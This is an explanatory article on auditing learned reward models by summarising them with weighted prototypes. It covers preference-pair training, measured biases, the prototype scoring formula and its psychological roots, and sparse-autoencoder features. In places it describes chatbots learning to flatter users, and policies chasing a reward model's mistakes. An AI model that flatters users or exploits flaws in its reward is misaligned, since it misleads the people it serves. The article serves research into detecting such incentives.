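# Summarising a learned reward model with weighted prototypes

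## Reward models and the idea of summarising one by examples

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is. AI developers train it on choices that people have made between responses. They then use its scores to train a second system, usually the language model behind a chatbot, because this training produces far more text than people could grade. The second system tends towards whatever scores well. If that includes flattery, the chatbot learns to flatter, so developers have good reason to find out what a reward model rewards before using it for training. One proposal is to summarise the model by a few typical examples, or prototypes, along with weights that show which features of a response matter.

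### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one of which a person has marked as preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early model that followed written instructions. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

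A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects scores to choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of response a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over all pairs in the data.

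The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten to every score changes none of the probabilities. The added constant can even be a different c(x) for each prompt x, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the constant cancels. If a poem scores 4 and a piece of tax advice scores 2, that doesn't show the poem is the better response, because training never compared them. The zero point is also arbitrary. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same one-word answers to the same question. The average score was −30.4 for one model and +16.6 for another.

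The score then steers the second system. In InstructGPT the language model wrote a response y to a prompt x, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raised the probability of responses with a high value of

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π is the probability that the language model now assigns to the response, π₀ the probability before this stage of training, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away. The penalty limits how far the language model can chase the reward model's mistakes. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, lists other uses, of which the simplest is best-of-N: generate N responses, keep the one with the highest score. A constant added to all the responses to one prompt changes neither the best-of-N winner nor the policy that maximises the PPO objective. So a summary can ignore absolute levels, but it has to get the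 differences within a prompt right.

The 2022 model predicted 72.4% of the choices of the contractors who had supplied its training data, and 69.6% of the choices of contractors whose data it had not seen. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the model's accuracy was about as high as could be expected. Accuracy is still a weak test of a reward model, because a network can match people as often as they match each other and yet make all its errors in the same direction.

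### From a representation to one number

Most reward models of this kind began as language models. Ouyang and colleagues removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into predictions of the next word, and trained the rest to output a single number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for taking reward models apart, writes the usual design as

r = w·h + b

The vector h is the representation, the list of numbers by which the network encodes the whole prompt and response at its final layer. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely studied open model, it has 4,096 entries. The reward head multiplies each entry by a fixed weight in w, adds the products, and adds a constant b, which drops out of every comparison. (Some newer reward models write a critique instead of, or as well as, a score. Prototype summaries are aimed at the ones that return a number.)

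A weighted sum is one of the most transparent parts of a neural network, but nobody knows what the 4,096 entries stand for, because 32 layers of computation produced them. Nadaf split the score exactly into the contributions of those layers' components, then swapped components between preferred and rejected responses to see which ones changed the score. Ranking the components by contribution gave a different order from ranking them by the effect of swapping them. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for the Skywork model and −0.027 for a second model, ArmoRM, over about 695 preference pairs each. This is one author's result on two models, but it suggests that a component's share of the sum is not a reliable measure of its importance.

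An auditor who sees that one response scored 3.1 and another 1.4 can work out that the model gives the first an 85% chance of winning, but can't tell whether it scored higher because it was correct, because it was longer, or because it agreed with the user. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) traces this difficulty to the data, since a person who picks a response weighs several things at once but records only the choice.

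### Unwanted preferences in current models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent measurements, which tested five open reward models directly rather than through a summary. Four were at or near the top of the public rankings. The fifth dates from 2023 and is built on an older network called DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, they took school mathematics problems and prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (roughly 170 to 185 words each), and the same correct answer padded to an average of 477 words. A sound model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without the padding. They tested flattery only narrowly, as agreement with the user. The user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model otherwise gets right, and they record how often the model then scores the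 wrong answer higher. They also put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers and measured how much accuracy fell.

| Reward model | Picks correct answer, concise | Picks correct answer, padded | Sides with user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost to hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 points |
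| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 points |

The old model could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it scored the right answer higher only when that answer was the long one. The four newer models have the opposite bias, towards short answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length and, on this test, overcorrected. An auditor who held the common belief that reward models give long answers higher scores would have been wrong about four of the five.

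Fein and colleagues also tried to repair the models by finding the direction in the representation that separated, for example, padded from concise answers, and subtracting it. This worked well for length and hedging, but it failed for sycophancy because they could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones. This matters for any summary that relies on a list of features, since length is plausibly a single feature but this result suggests that sycophancy is hard to separate from behaviour the model ought to reward.

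Style also affects scores, but less strongly. The same study found that scores correlate weakly with how typical a text is of a particular language model's writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type can also shift a score. The biases are connected. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that correcting for length is most likely to push the second system towards sycophancy and displays of confidence, so an auditor who checks one feature at a time may see one problem replaced by another.

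Christian and colleagues had each reward model score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000 of them, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two models from the same developer had different top answers, "love" and "wonder" in one and "freedom" in the other. In the second, "homosexuals" ranked near the very bottom, among fragments of program code. The researchers then compared the models with a website on which some 12,500 internet users had ranked more than 7,000 people, things and concepts. "Black people" ranked about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. The researchers suggest this is because such terms appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety training data, which is plausible, but they did not test it. One-word answers differ greatly from ordinary chatbot replies, and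 the website's users are not a representative sample. Even so, it seems very unlikely that anyone chose the models' ranking deliberately.

Reading the preference data might not have exposed these quirks either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value differences between reward models to the language models they started from, Llama or Gemma. It reproduces the differences in new reward models while holding the source and amount of preference data constant.

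### The early case for an audit

Before these results, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) had already given two reasons to inspect the reward model itself before training anything on it. First, when a trained system misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Second, a goal may be much simpler than the behaviour that achieves it. For example, a passenger can predict that a driver will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns along the way.

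Their clearest example is a toy world in which an agent earns 1 point for stepping onto a goal square. They trained a network to predict that reward, and on ordinary episodes it matched the true reward closely. A map of the pixels that affected the output made them suspicious, so they tested the network on situations they built by hand. It returned about 1 when they deleted the goal from the picture, and about 0 when there were two goals and the agent was on one of them. The network had learned to detect "no goal visible" instead of "agent on the goal". The two coincide in ordinary play because the agent covers the goal when it arrives. In the Atari game Seaquest, a similar network relied mainly on the score display.

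Agents trained on the faulty reward in the two-goal world did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, so an error in the learned reward need not lead to bad behaviour. The fault would become serious in a world that contained, for example, an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head straight for it. Michaud and colleagues warned that their tools could create a false sense of security, since the tools can reveal problems but are not guaranteed to.

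### Prototypes, values and feature weights

A prototype is a real or constructed example that stands for a group of cases the reward model treats alike. In an invented example, a summary contains a worked solution with the right answer, weighted +1.5; a reply that warmly repeats the user's mistake, weighted +0.8; and a correct but hesitant answer, weighted −0.6. The more a new response resembles a prototype, the more that prototype's weight raises or lowers its score. An auditor could spot sycophancy from the +0.8 weight, whereas measuring it for the table above required a purpose-built experiment.

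Such a summary describes the whole model, using the same prototypes for every input. An explanation of a single decision shows why the model scored one response above another, perhaps by pointing to the nearest examples, and the next decision may need a different explanation. Even many good explanations of single decisions can miss a pattern in the model's behaviour that appears only in other decisions. A summary that is right on average can still be wrong about the particular pair of responses an auditor is examining.

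The phrase "weighted prototypes" also covers two kinds of weight. A feature weight sets how much a difference in one feature counts when similarity is computed. A prototype value is the amount that resemblance to a given prototype adds to the score. If the worked solution above is long, a heavy feature weight on length means that short solutions no longer resemble it, however correct they are, and lose most of its +1.5. Reducing the prototype's value to +0.5 leaves the resemblance unchanged but makes it add less to the score. A heavy feature weight on length shows that length matters to the comparison, but whether length raises or lowers the score depends on the values of the long and short prototypes.

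Michaud and colleagues (2020) raised a serious objection to earlier work by Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos that fitted decision trees to reward functions. The original reward function may contain failures that the simplified copy leaves out. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) add that one can sometimes rewrite a reward function in a simpler form that provably leads to the same best behaviour, but a simple model fitted to the original, such as a prototype summary, will usually not be equivalent to it.

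One could also avoid the copy by building a readable reward from the start. Gaebler and colleagues turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria and used a weighted sum of 89 of them as the reward. They found an incentive for sycophancy in the fitted reward and corrected it. This result is encouraging for readable weights in general, but the approach does not help someone who has to audit an existing reward model.

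The evidence for that person is indirect, because no published study seems to have fitted a prototype summary to a finished language reward model and then tested it on human auditors. The nearest work concerns image and text classifiers built on prototypes, other ways of explaining reward models, and robots. Whether the idea holds up depends on three questions. The first is whether the summary is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the reward model's own choices between responses to the same prompt, including its mistakes. The second is whether it helps auditors catch a bad incentive they would otherwise have missed. The third is where similarity misleads, since two responses can be close together when compared on 4,096 unlabelled numbers for reasons that no reader of the examples would guess.

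## How weighted prototypes turn similarity into a score

A prototype summary scores a response in two steps. It measures how closely the response resembles each prototype, then adds up the prototype values in proportion to those resemblances. In symbols, the score of a response x is

score(x) = Σₖ vₖ exp(−Σⱼ wⱼ (xⱼ − pₖⱼ)²)

where xⱼ is the response's value on feature j, pₖⱼ is prototype k's value on the same feature, wⱼ is the feature weight and vₖ is the prototype value. The inner sum is a squared distance in which each feature counts according to its weight. The exponential turns distance into similarity, which is 1 for a response identical to the prototype, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 4. Feature weights can't be negative, because a negative weight would make two responses more alike the more they differed. Prototype values can have either sign.

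The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference, exactly as it does for the reward model itself.

### A worked example

Suppose each response is described by three features, each running from 0 to 1: correctness, length, and agreement with the user. How to obtain such features from a reward model is a separate problem. Their weights are 4, 1 and 2, and the summary contains three prototypes, each named by an auditor. Response a is correct, fairly short and mildly agreeable, at (0.9, 0.4, 0.4). Response b is mostly wrong, long and flattering, at (0.3, 0.9, 0.9).

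| Prototype | Correctness, length, agreement | Value | Similarity to a | Adds to a | Similarity to b | Adds to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 | +2 | 0.97 | +1.94 | 0.15 | +0.29 |
| Flattering error | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 | +1 | 0.07 | +0.07 | 0.95 | +0.95 |
| Curt error | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 | −1 | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.29 | −0.29 |
| Total (before rounding) | | | | 1.88 | | 0.96 |

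For instance, the squared distance from b to the sound answer is 4 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.4² = 1.92. That gives a similarity of 0.15, which is multiplied by the value of +2 to give 0.29 points. Overall, a scores 0.92 points higher than b, so the summary predicts that the reward model prefers a with probability 0.72.

Lowering the weight on correctness from 4 to 1, with everything else unchanged, reduces the score of response a to 1.68, raises that of b to 1.55, and lowers the probability for a to 0.53. Because b's mistakes now separate it much less from the sound answer, its similarity to that prototype rises from 0.15 to 0.43. Response a also becomes much more similar to the curt error. Changing a prototype's value, by contrast, leaves every similarity as it was. With the original weights, cutting the flattering error's value from +1 to 0 lowers b's score to about 0.01 and raises the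 probability for a to 0.86.

### What an auditor can read off

The flattering error is the worrying row in the table because it is wrong but agrees with the user, and under the summary, responses score higher for resembling it. The curt error has the same correctness (0.2), yet the two values differ by two points, so the difference must come from length, agreement or both.

The formula can separate the effects of agreement and length. A response identical to the curt error scores −0.42. Raising only its agreement to 0.9 increases the score to 0.40, whereas raising only its length to 0.8 increases it to 0.03. So if the summary is right, flattery raises the score nearly twice as much as padding. An auditor can test this by editing real responses and rescoring them with the reward model.

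The prototype that a response resembles most may not be the one that affects its score most. Consider a middling response at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It is closer to the curt error (similarity 0.59) than to the sound answer (0.53), so a display of only the nearest prototype would suggest that the model penalises it. But it scores 0.93, about the same as b, because the sound answer's value of +2 outweighs its slightly lower similarity. Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, describe the same fault in image classifiers. One of them, PIPNet, had learned average weights of 14.1 for blue jays and 8.7 for green jays, so a fairly weak resemblance to a blue jay can count for more than a stronger resemblance to a green one. A summary can avoid this fault by always showing each prototype's similarity multiplied by its value,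 rather than the similarity alone.

A negative value on the curt error can be read as a penalty for resembling it or a reward for not resembling it. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish the two, because some classifiers subtract points for a pattern that is present and others count a missing pattern as evidence. In a reward summary the two are equivalent. If s is the similarity, −s equals (1 − s) − 1, and the constant −1 cancels out of every comparison.

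A response with perfect correctness, at (1.0, 0.4, 0.4), scores 1.83, slightly less than a, because its correctness exceeds the sound answer's 0.9, which moves it away from that prototype. Perhaps the reward model prefers a correctness of 0.9 to 1.0, but it seems much more likely that someone placed the prototype at 0.9 because typical good answers sit there. Placing a prototype at a typical example is a poor way to represent a preference for as much correctness as possible.

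### Preferences that a list of feature weights cannot express

A simpler alternative is to write the score as c₁ × correctness + c₂ × length + c₃ × agreement and give the auditor the three signed coefficients. This list is easier to read than a set of weighted prototypes, and it is probably the better summary where it fits the reward model. It fails when a feature's effect changes direction or depends on other features.

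Weighted prototypes can represent a preference for medium-length responses, which a plain list of feature weights can't. In the worked example, with correctness held at 0.9 and agreement at 0.5, a response of zero length scores 1.49, one of medium length 1.97 and one of maximum length 1.59. A plain list would have to score the medium response exactly halfway between the other two. An analyst could add squared length to the list as a fourth feature, but would first have to suspect the pattern, whereas prototypes can capture it without that suspicion.

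A plain list also fails on agreement, because the effect of agreement depends on correctness. Raising agreement from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the score of a correct, medium-length response by 0.46, but raises the score of a response with correctness 0.2 by 0.57. A plain list has only one coefficient for agreement, so it would average the two effects to nearly zero and hide the incentive an auditor is looking for. Fein and colleagues' failed attempt to remove sycophancy suggests that real reward models contain interactions of roughly this kind.

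The drawback is that far from the prototypes, every similarity approaches zero and so does the score, so the summary predicts a coin toss between any two very unusual responses. Saralajew and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf that classifiers of this type lose confidence far from their prototypes, and they use it to explain why such classifiers are good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. This is useful in a classifier, but a summary of a reward model should match the reward model, and a linear reward head doesn't level off: the further a representation moves in the rewarded direction, the higher the score. Training a language model against the reward pushes its responses in that direction, so the summary may predict indifference just where the reward model's preferences are strongest and strangest. Responses have little room to move that far when they are described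 by three features confined to the range 0 to 1, but they have plenty in a large representation.

### Borrowed from a theory of human categories

The formula comes from psychology, where it describes how people sort things into categories. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model, published in 1986, assumes that people remember individual examples of a category and classify a new object by its similarity to them. The book chapter *The generalized context model* (2012) gives the example of birds, a category that consists of the individual birds a person remembers rather than a definition.

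Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, gives the equations. The version closest to a prototype summary computes the similarity of objects i and j as

sᵢⱼ = exp(−c Σₘ wₘ (xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ)²)

where the attention weights wₘ add up to 1 and the sensitivity c sets how quickly similarity fades overall. The worked example has c = 7 and attention weights of 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. Leaving out a term for response bias, the probability that a person puts an object into category 1 is its summed similarity to the examples of category 1, divided by its summed similarity to the examples of both categories.

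Nosofsky tested the model on 308 undergraduates with sixteen semicircles that differed slightly in size and in the angle of a line drawn inside them. One group learned to name the size and angle of each semicircle, and he used their confusions to estimate the perceptual distances between the semicircles. Four other groups learned to sort the same semicircles into two categories, each group under a different rule. The distances predicted the sorting accurately, as long as he let the attention weights vary with the rule. For example, one semicircle left out of training looked very like a trained member of category 2, but its angle put it with category 1. A model based on overall similarity predicts category 2. If learners attend mainly to the angle, differences in size count for less and the semicircle becomes more similar to the members of category 1. He analysed only participants who had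 learned the task reasonably well, which excluded about half of the group that sorted by angle.

The feature weights began as a model of attention, and it is fair to think of them that way. There is less evidence for the exact shape of the curve. In the naming task, squared distance fitted best, accounting for 96% of the variance, while the best version that used plain distance accounted for 91%. But the semicircles in that task were hard to tell apart, and Nosofsky reports that for objects people can easily distinguish, similarity seems to fall off with plain distance. Two 200-word chatbot replies are easy to tell apart, so an auditor's sense of how similar they are may well follow a different curve from the one in the formula.

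A second difference is the number of examples kept. *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory*, a commentary on a 2024 study of human categorisation, contrasts the two traditional options. A prototype model compares a new object with one point per category, and an exemplar model compares it with every stored example. Both use attention weights. A reward summary falls between the two, with a handful of examples, several of which may move the score in the same direction. The prototype values also have a forerunner in ALCOVE, a neural network that Kruschke built on Nosofsky's model. ALCOVE learns which dimensions are relevant and how strongly to associate each example with each category.

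Researchers still use the generalized context model to study people. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) builds on it to simulate how people use explanations to guess a classifier's output. In a preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud while predicting labels for items described by five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some explanations gave the importance of each feature but not its direction. Students used three different strategies with these, and some looked for patterns in the importance scores while ignoring the feature values, an approach the researchers call flawed. When the explanations included direction, every student settled on adding up the contributions. The study is small, and its importance scores described single decisions, whereas a summary's feature weights describe the whole model. But feature weights also lack direction, so an auditor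 who sees only the weights could easily make the same mistake.

### Learning the weights, and weighting combinations

Engineers developed similar machinery for classification under the name learning vector quantization, or LVQ, a method due to Teuvo Kohonen. An LVQ classifier places labelled prototypes among the data and gives each new item the label of the nearest one. To train the usual modern version, one minimises the sum over all training examples of

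(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype with the correct label and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype with a wrong label. Each term lies between −1 and 1 and is negative when the classifier gets the example right. Every training step pulls the nearest correct prototype towards the example and pushes the nearest wrong one away.

Relevance LVQ learns the feature weights, called relevances, at the same time as the prototypes. In *Generalized Relevance Learning Grassmann Quantization*, Mohammadi, Babai and Wilkinson (2024) write its distance as Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − pⱼ)², which is the inner sum of the scoring formula with the relevances λ in place of w. They argue that prototypes and relevances together explain a classifier, since the prototypes show typical values for each class and the relevances show which features separate the classes.

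One weight per feature still misses something. As Ghosh, Tino and Bunte (2020), in *Visualisation and knowledge discovery from interpretable models*, point out, it takes no account of features that matter only in combination. Matrix LVQ replaces the list of weights with a square table of numbers Λ, and the distance becomes

d(x, p) = (x − p)ᵀ Λ (x − p), with Λ = ΩᵀΩ

Here ᵀ marks a transpose, and writing Λ as ΩᵀΩ guarantees that no distance is negative. Multiplying by Ω mixes the original features into new ones, and the formula gives the ordinary squared distance measured on those new features. If Λ is diagonal, the formula goes back to one weight per feature.

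Sycophancy is a good example because it involves agreement that correctness doesn't justify. Suppose Ω computes a single mixture, correctness minus agreement. Then Λ has 1 on the diagonal for correctness, 1 for agreement, 0 for length, and −1 in the two cells where correctness and agreement meet. If a response's correctness and agreement both rise by 0.4, its distance from where it started is 0, since the gap between the two hasn't changed. With separate weights of 1 on correctness and agreement, the distance would be 0.32. In *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations*, Canducci, Abdi and colleagues (2025) interpret the diagonal of Λ as the importance of each feature and the other cells as dependencies between features. An auditor who saw only the diagonal here would learn that correctness and agreement both matter, but not that the distance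 depends only on the gap between them.

The extra expressiveness makes the summary longer. With ten features, separate weights take ten numbers and a matrix takes 55, counting each symmetrical pair once. Ghosh and colleagues also describe a variant that gives every prototype its own matrix, so that length could matter among correct answers but not among wrong ones. Five prototypes would then need 275 numbers, not counting the prototypes themselves. A single matrix over all 4,096 entries of the Skywork model's representation would have about 8.4 million numbers, which is too many for a summary.

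Another difference is that LVQ uses only the nearest prototype to choose a label, while in a reward summary every prototype contributes to the score. Both LVQ and the reward summary use a learned distance.

### Two prototypes can imitate any linear reward head

That distance has an awkward property. Take one good prototype p and one bad prototype n, and instead of adding exponentials, score a response by how much further it is from the bad one:

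score(x) = d(x, n) − d(x, p)

Multiplying out the distance to any prototype q gives xᵀΛx − 2qᵀΛx + qᵀΛq. The first term is the same for both prototypes and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

d(x, n) − d(x, p) = 2(p − n)ᵀΛx + constant

The score no longer has squared terms and is a weighted sum of the features. Nosofsky's rule gives the same result. With a single remembered example in each category, the probability of choosing p's category is sigmoid(d(x, n) − d(x, p)).

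A reward head is also a weighted sum. Call its own weights u, to keep w for the feature weights. Two prototypes placed in the space of representations reproduce it exactly, up to a constant, whenever

2Λ(p − n) = u

If every feature has weight 1, any vector n satisfies this condition when p = n + u/2. There are therefore infinitely many pairs of p and n, and changing the weights gives infinitely many more.

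Suppose an auditor is examining a reward head that works directly on the three features used earlier. It gives 2 points per unit of correctness, 0.4 per unit of length and 1.2 per unit of agreement. Both of the following summaries reproduce it perfectly.

| | Weights on correctness, length, agreement | Good prototype | Bad prototype | 2 × weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 1, 1, 1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.0, 0.4, 1.2 |
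| Summary B | 2, 0.25, 3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 | 2.0, 0.4, 1.2 |

A reader of summary A would conclude that the features matter equally and that good responses differ from bad ones mostly in being correct. A reader of summary B would conclude that agreement matters most if they went by the weights, or that length does if they went by the contrast between the prototypes. Yet both summaries score response a exactly 0.4 higher than response b, and they agree on every other pair too, so no test of fidelity can choose between them. The scores determine only the last column, the product of weight and prototype difference, so neither the weights nor the prototypes can be interpreted alone. Mohammadi and colleagues are right that one should look at both, but for this kind of score that requires multiplying each weight by the corresponding prototype difference.

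With a full matrix the freedom is greater still. Pick any two responses, as long as the reward model scores one of them above the other; a recipe and a limerick will do. Call the higher-scoring one p and the other n, and set

Λ = uuᵀ / [2u·(p − n)]

This satisfies the condition, so the recipe and the limerick are exact prototypes of the whole reward head. With this Λ, the distance between two responses is the squared difference between their scores, divided by a constant. Two responses therefore count as similar if the reward model scores them the same. This makes the summary circular, because it explains a high score by resemblance to a good example and the resemblance by the high score.

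Λ here has rank one, meaning that it responds to a single direction. Canducci and colleagues note that a linear classifier corresponds to a matrix of this form and that its feature relevances are the squares of the classifier's coefficients. Squaring removes the sign, so a relevance of 0.16 for length could mean 0.4 points for long answers or 0.4 points against them. Fein and colleagues found an unexpected preference for short answers, so an auditor can't safely guess the sign.

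In principle, the exponential formula mostly avoids this problem. If one knew the exact score at every point in a continuous range of the features, only one set of weights, prototypes and values would fit (apart from a prototype's position on a feature with zero weight). In practice, different summaries can still give almost the same scores, because the exponential is nearly a straight line when the weights are small. For example, multiplying all the weights in summaries A and B by 0.05 and giving the good prototypes a value of +20 and the bad ones −20 puts response a ahead of b by 0.392 in one summary and 0.391 in the other under the exponential formula. No realistic amount of data would distinguish the two. Very small weights combined with large values of opposite sign are therefore a warning that the prototypes are only approximating a straight line, and that a plain list of coefficients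 would be a less misleading summary.

Real data add another source of ambiguity. Lövdal and Biehl (2024) demonstrated this with matrix LVQ in *Iterated Relevance Matrix Analysis (IRMA) for the identification of class-discriminative subspaces*. They trained a classifier to separate benign from malignant breast samples, using 569 samples with 30 measured features. Almost all of the learned matrix lay along one direction. They then barred the classifier from using that direction and trained it again. The second classifier was practically as accurate as the first, and its two most important features had looked irrelevant before. These were two different classifiers, whereas the table above shows two descriptions of the same one, but the consequence for an auditor is much the same. A low weight on a feature may mean only that the classifier could separate the classes using other features.

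Units cause a milder version of the problem. If length runs from 0 to 1,000 words instead of from 0 to 1, its weight must be a million times smaller to give the same distances. Nosofsky had this problem in his naming task, where the data could not separate the attention weights from the positions of the semicircles, so he fixed the weights at a default. Lövdal and Biehl rescaled every feature to the same spread before training, and without that step the feature weights cannot be meaningfully compared.

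Anyone building such a summary can take two precautions. The first is to require the prototypes to be real responses and to choose the distance before looking at the scores. Two prototypes will then rarely reproduce a reward head exactly, so a close fit is some evidence. The second is to follow Lövdal and Biehl's procedure by fitting the summary, then fitting it again with the direction it relied on excluded. If the second version predicts the reward model's choices about as well as the first, the auditor should see both.

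## Choosing the features that the weights describe

The worked examples so far described each response by its correctness, length and agreement with the user. A trained reward model represents each response only as several thousand unlabelled numbers, and a weight on one of them is useless to an auditor.

Studying the numbers one at a time rarely helps, because a network can spread a concept over many of them. Suppose one network stores correctness c and length l in separate entries, and its reward head computes 2c + 0.4l. A second network could store (c + l)/√2 and (l − c)/√2, with head weights of 1.70 and −1.13. Both networks give every response the same score, but each entry in the second mixes correctness with length, so the weight of −1.13 isn't a penalty for anything a person would recognise. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, think it unlikely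 that single dimensions of a real language model's representation are special.

The features therefore have to come from elsewhere. An analyst can name them in advance, extract them from the representation with a second network, or derive them from preference data or written principles. Researchers have tried all of these, but mostly to build new reward models with readable parts. Their results bear on whether readable features can carry the information a reward needs and whether the features' names are right. None of the studies below combines the features with prototypes.

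### Attributes named in advance

Dongyoung Go and colleagues introduced the simplest version, compositional preference models, in 2023. A language model rates each response on a short list of attributes, such as helpfulness and readability, and a regression on preference pairs gives each attribute one weight. This requires one rating per attribute for every response. As Gaebler and colleagues note, the attribute set is small and fixed, so nothing outside it can receive a weight.

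*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the attributes itself. It uses ten attributes, or concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. One part of the network uses a language model's representation of the prompt and response to predict a score for each concept and estimate the score's uncertainty. Another part computes a weight for each concept from the prompt alone. The reward is the weighted sum of the scores, so the response can affect the reward only through those ten scores.

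Training needs concept labels as well as preference labels, which makes eleven judgements per pair instead of one. To collect fewer labels, Laguna and colleagues requested only the concept labels that they expected to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Concept predictions improved faster than when they picked labels at random, but preference accuracy stayed about the same. An auditor therefore can't use preference accuracy to confirm that a feature called "honesty" measures honesty.

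The concept labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so a high concept accuracy means agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people. The concepts also overlap. Correctness, truthfulness and honesty would be hard to tell apart in most answers, so how the weight is split among them means little. Finally, the weights change with the prompt. This is realistic, since correctness should matter more in tax advice than in a poem, but it means an auditor would have to sample the weights over many prompts instead of reading a single list.

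### Features found by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a representation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. In one common design it computes

z = TopK(W₁(h − b)), ĥ = W₂z + b

where h is the representation and z the list of features. The matrix W₁ turns h into many more numbers than it had, and TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The matrix W₂ holds one fixed direction per feature, and adding up the directions of the surviving features, each multiplied by its strength, gives ĥ, an approximation of h. Training minimises the squared difference between h and ĥ. With only k features available for each text, the network does best if each feature stands for something that recurs in some texts and is absent from most.

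In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model called SARM around such features. They trained the autoencoder on 50 million sequences of web text, using the representations at the end of each sentence from a layer halfway through a Llama language model. The larger version, which starts from an 8-billion-parameter model, has about 65,500 features, of which at most 192 are active at once. They then discarded the upper half of the language model, froze the autoencoder's encoder, and trained the lower half and a linear reward head on about 80,000 preference pairs. The score is the sum of each active feature's strength times its weight.

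On RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering factuality, mathematics, safety and other areas, SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model described earlier and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. So a reward that is a plain sum of sparse features can be as accurate as an ordinary one, at least on this benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4.

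Whether people can understand the sum depends on the labels, which GPT-4o wrote after seeing the passages that activated each feature. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "calculations and programming". Two of its three published examples end in a boxed final answer, and the third is a sentence about reusable code that also appears among the examples for a feature labelled "general advice". A feature with a negative weight is labelled "derogatory and offensive". Its examples include a mild bar joke about nationalities and a passage on living frugally under an alias, yet GPT-4o reported no significant deviation from the theme. Other labels fit their examples better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training does not guarantee that the features match human concepts.

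In one test of SARM, increasing the weight of the feature most closely associated with safety raised the scores of good responses to safety prompts and barely moved the scores of other responses. This supports the interpretation of that one feature. However, training the lower half of the model after freezing the encoder changes the representations that the encoder receives, so the features of the finished SARM may differ from the ones the autoencoder originally learned.

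Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, used autoencoder features in a different way. They ran preferred and rejected responses through Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model, and counted how often each feature was active in each group. They kept the 128 features that most favoured the preferred responses and the 128 that most favoured the rejected ones, measured how far each representation points along those 256 directions, and trained a small reward head on the results with about 1,000 preference pairs per task. They also tried other inputs to the head:

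| Input to the reward head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full representation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Autoencoder activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

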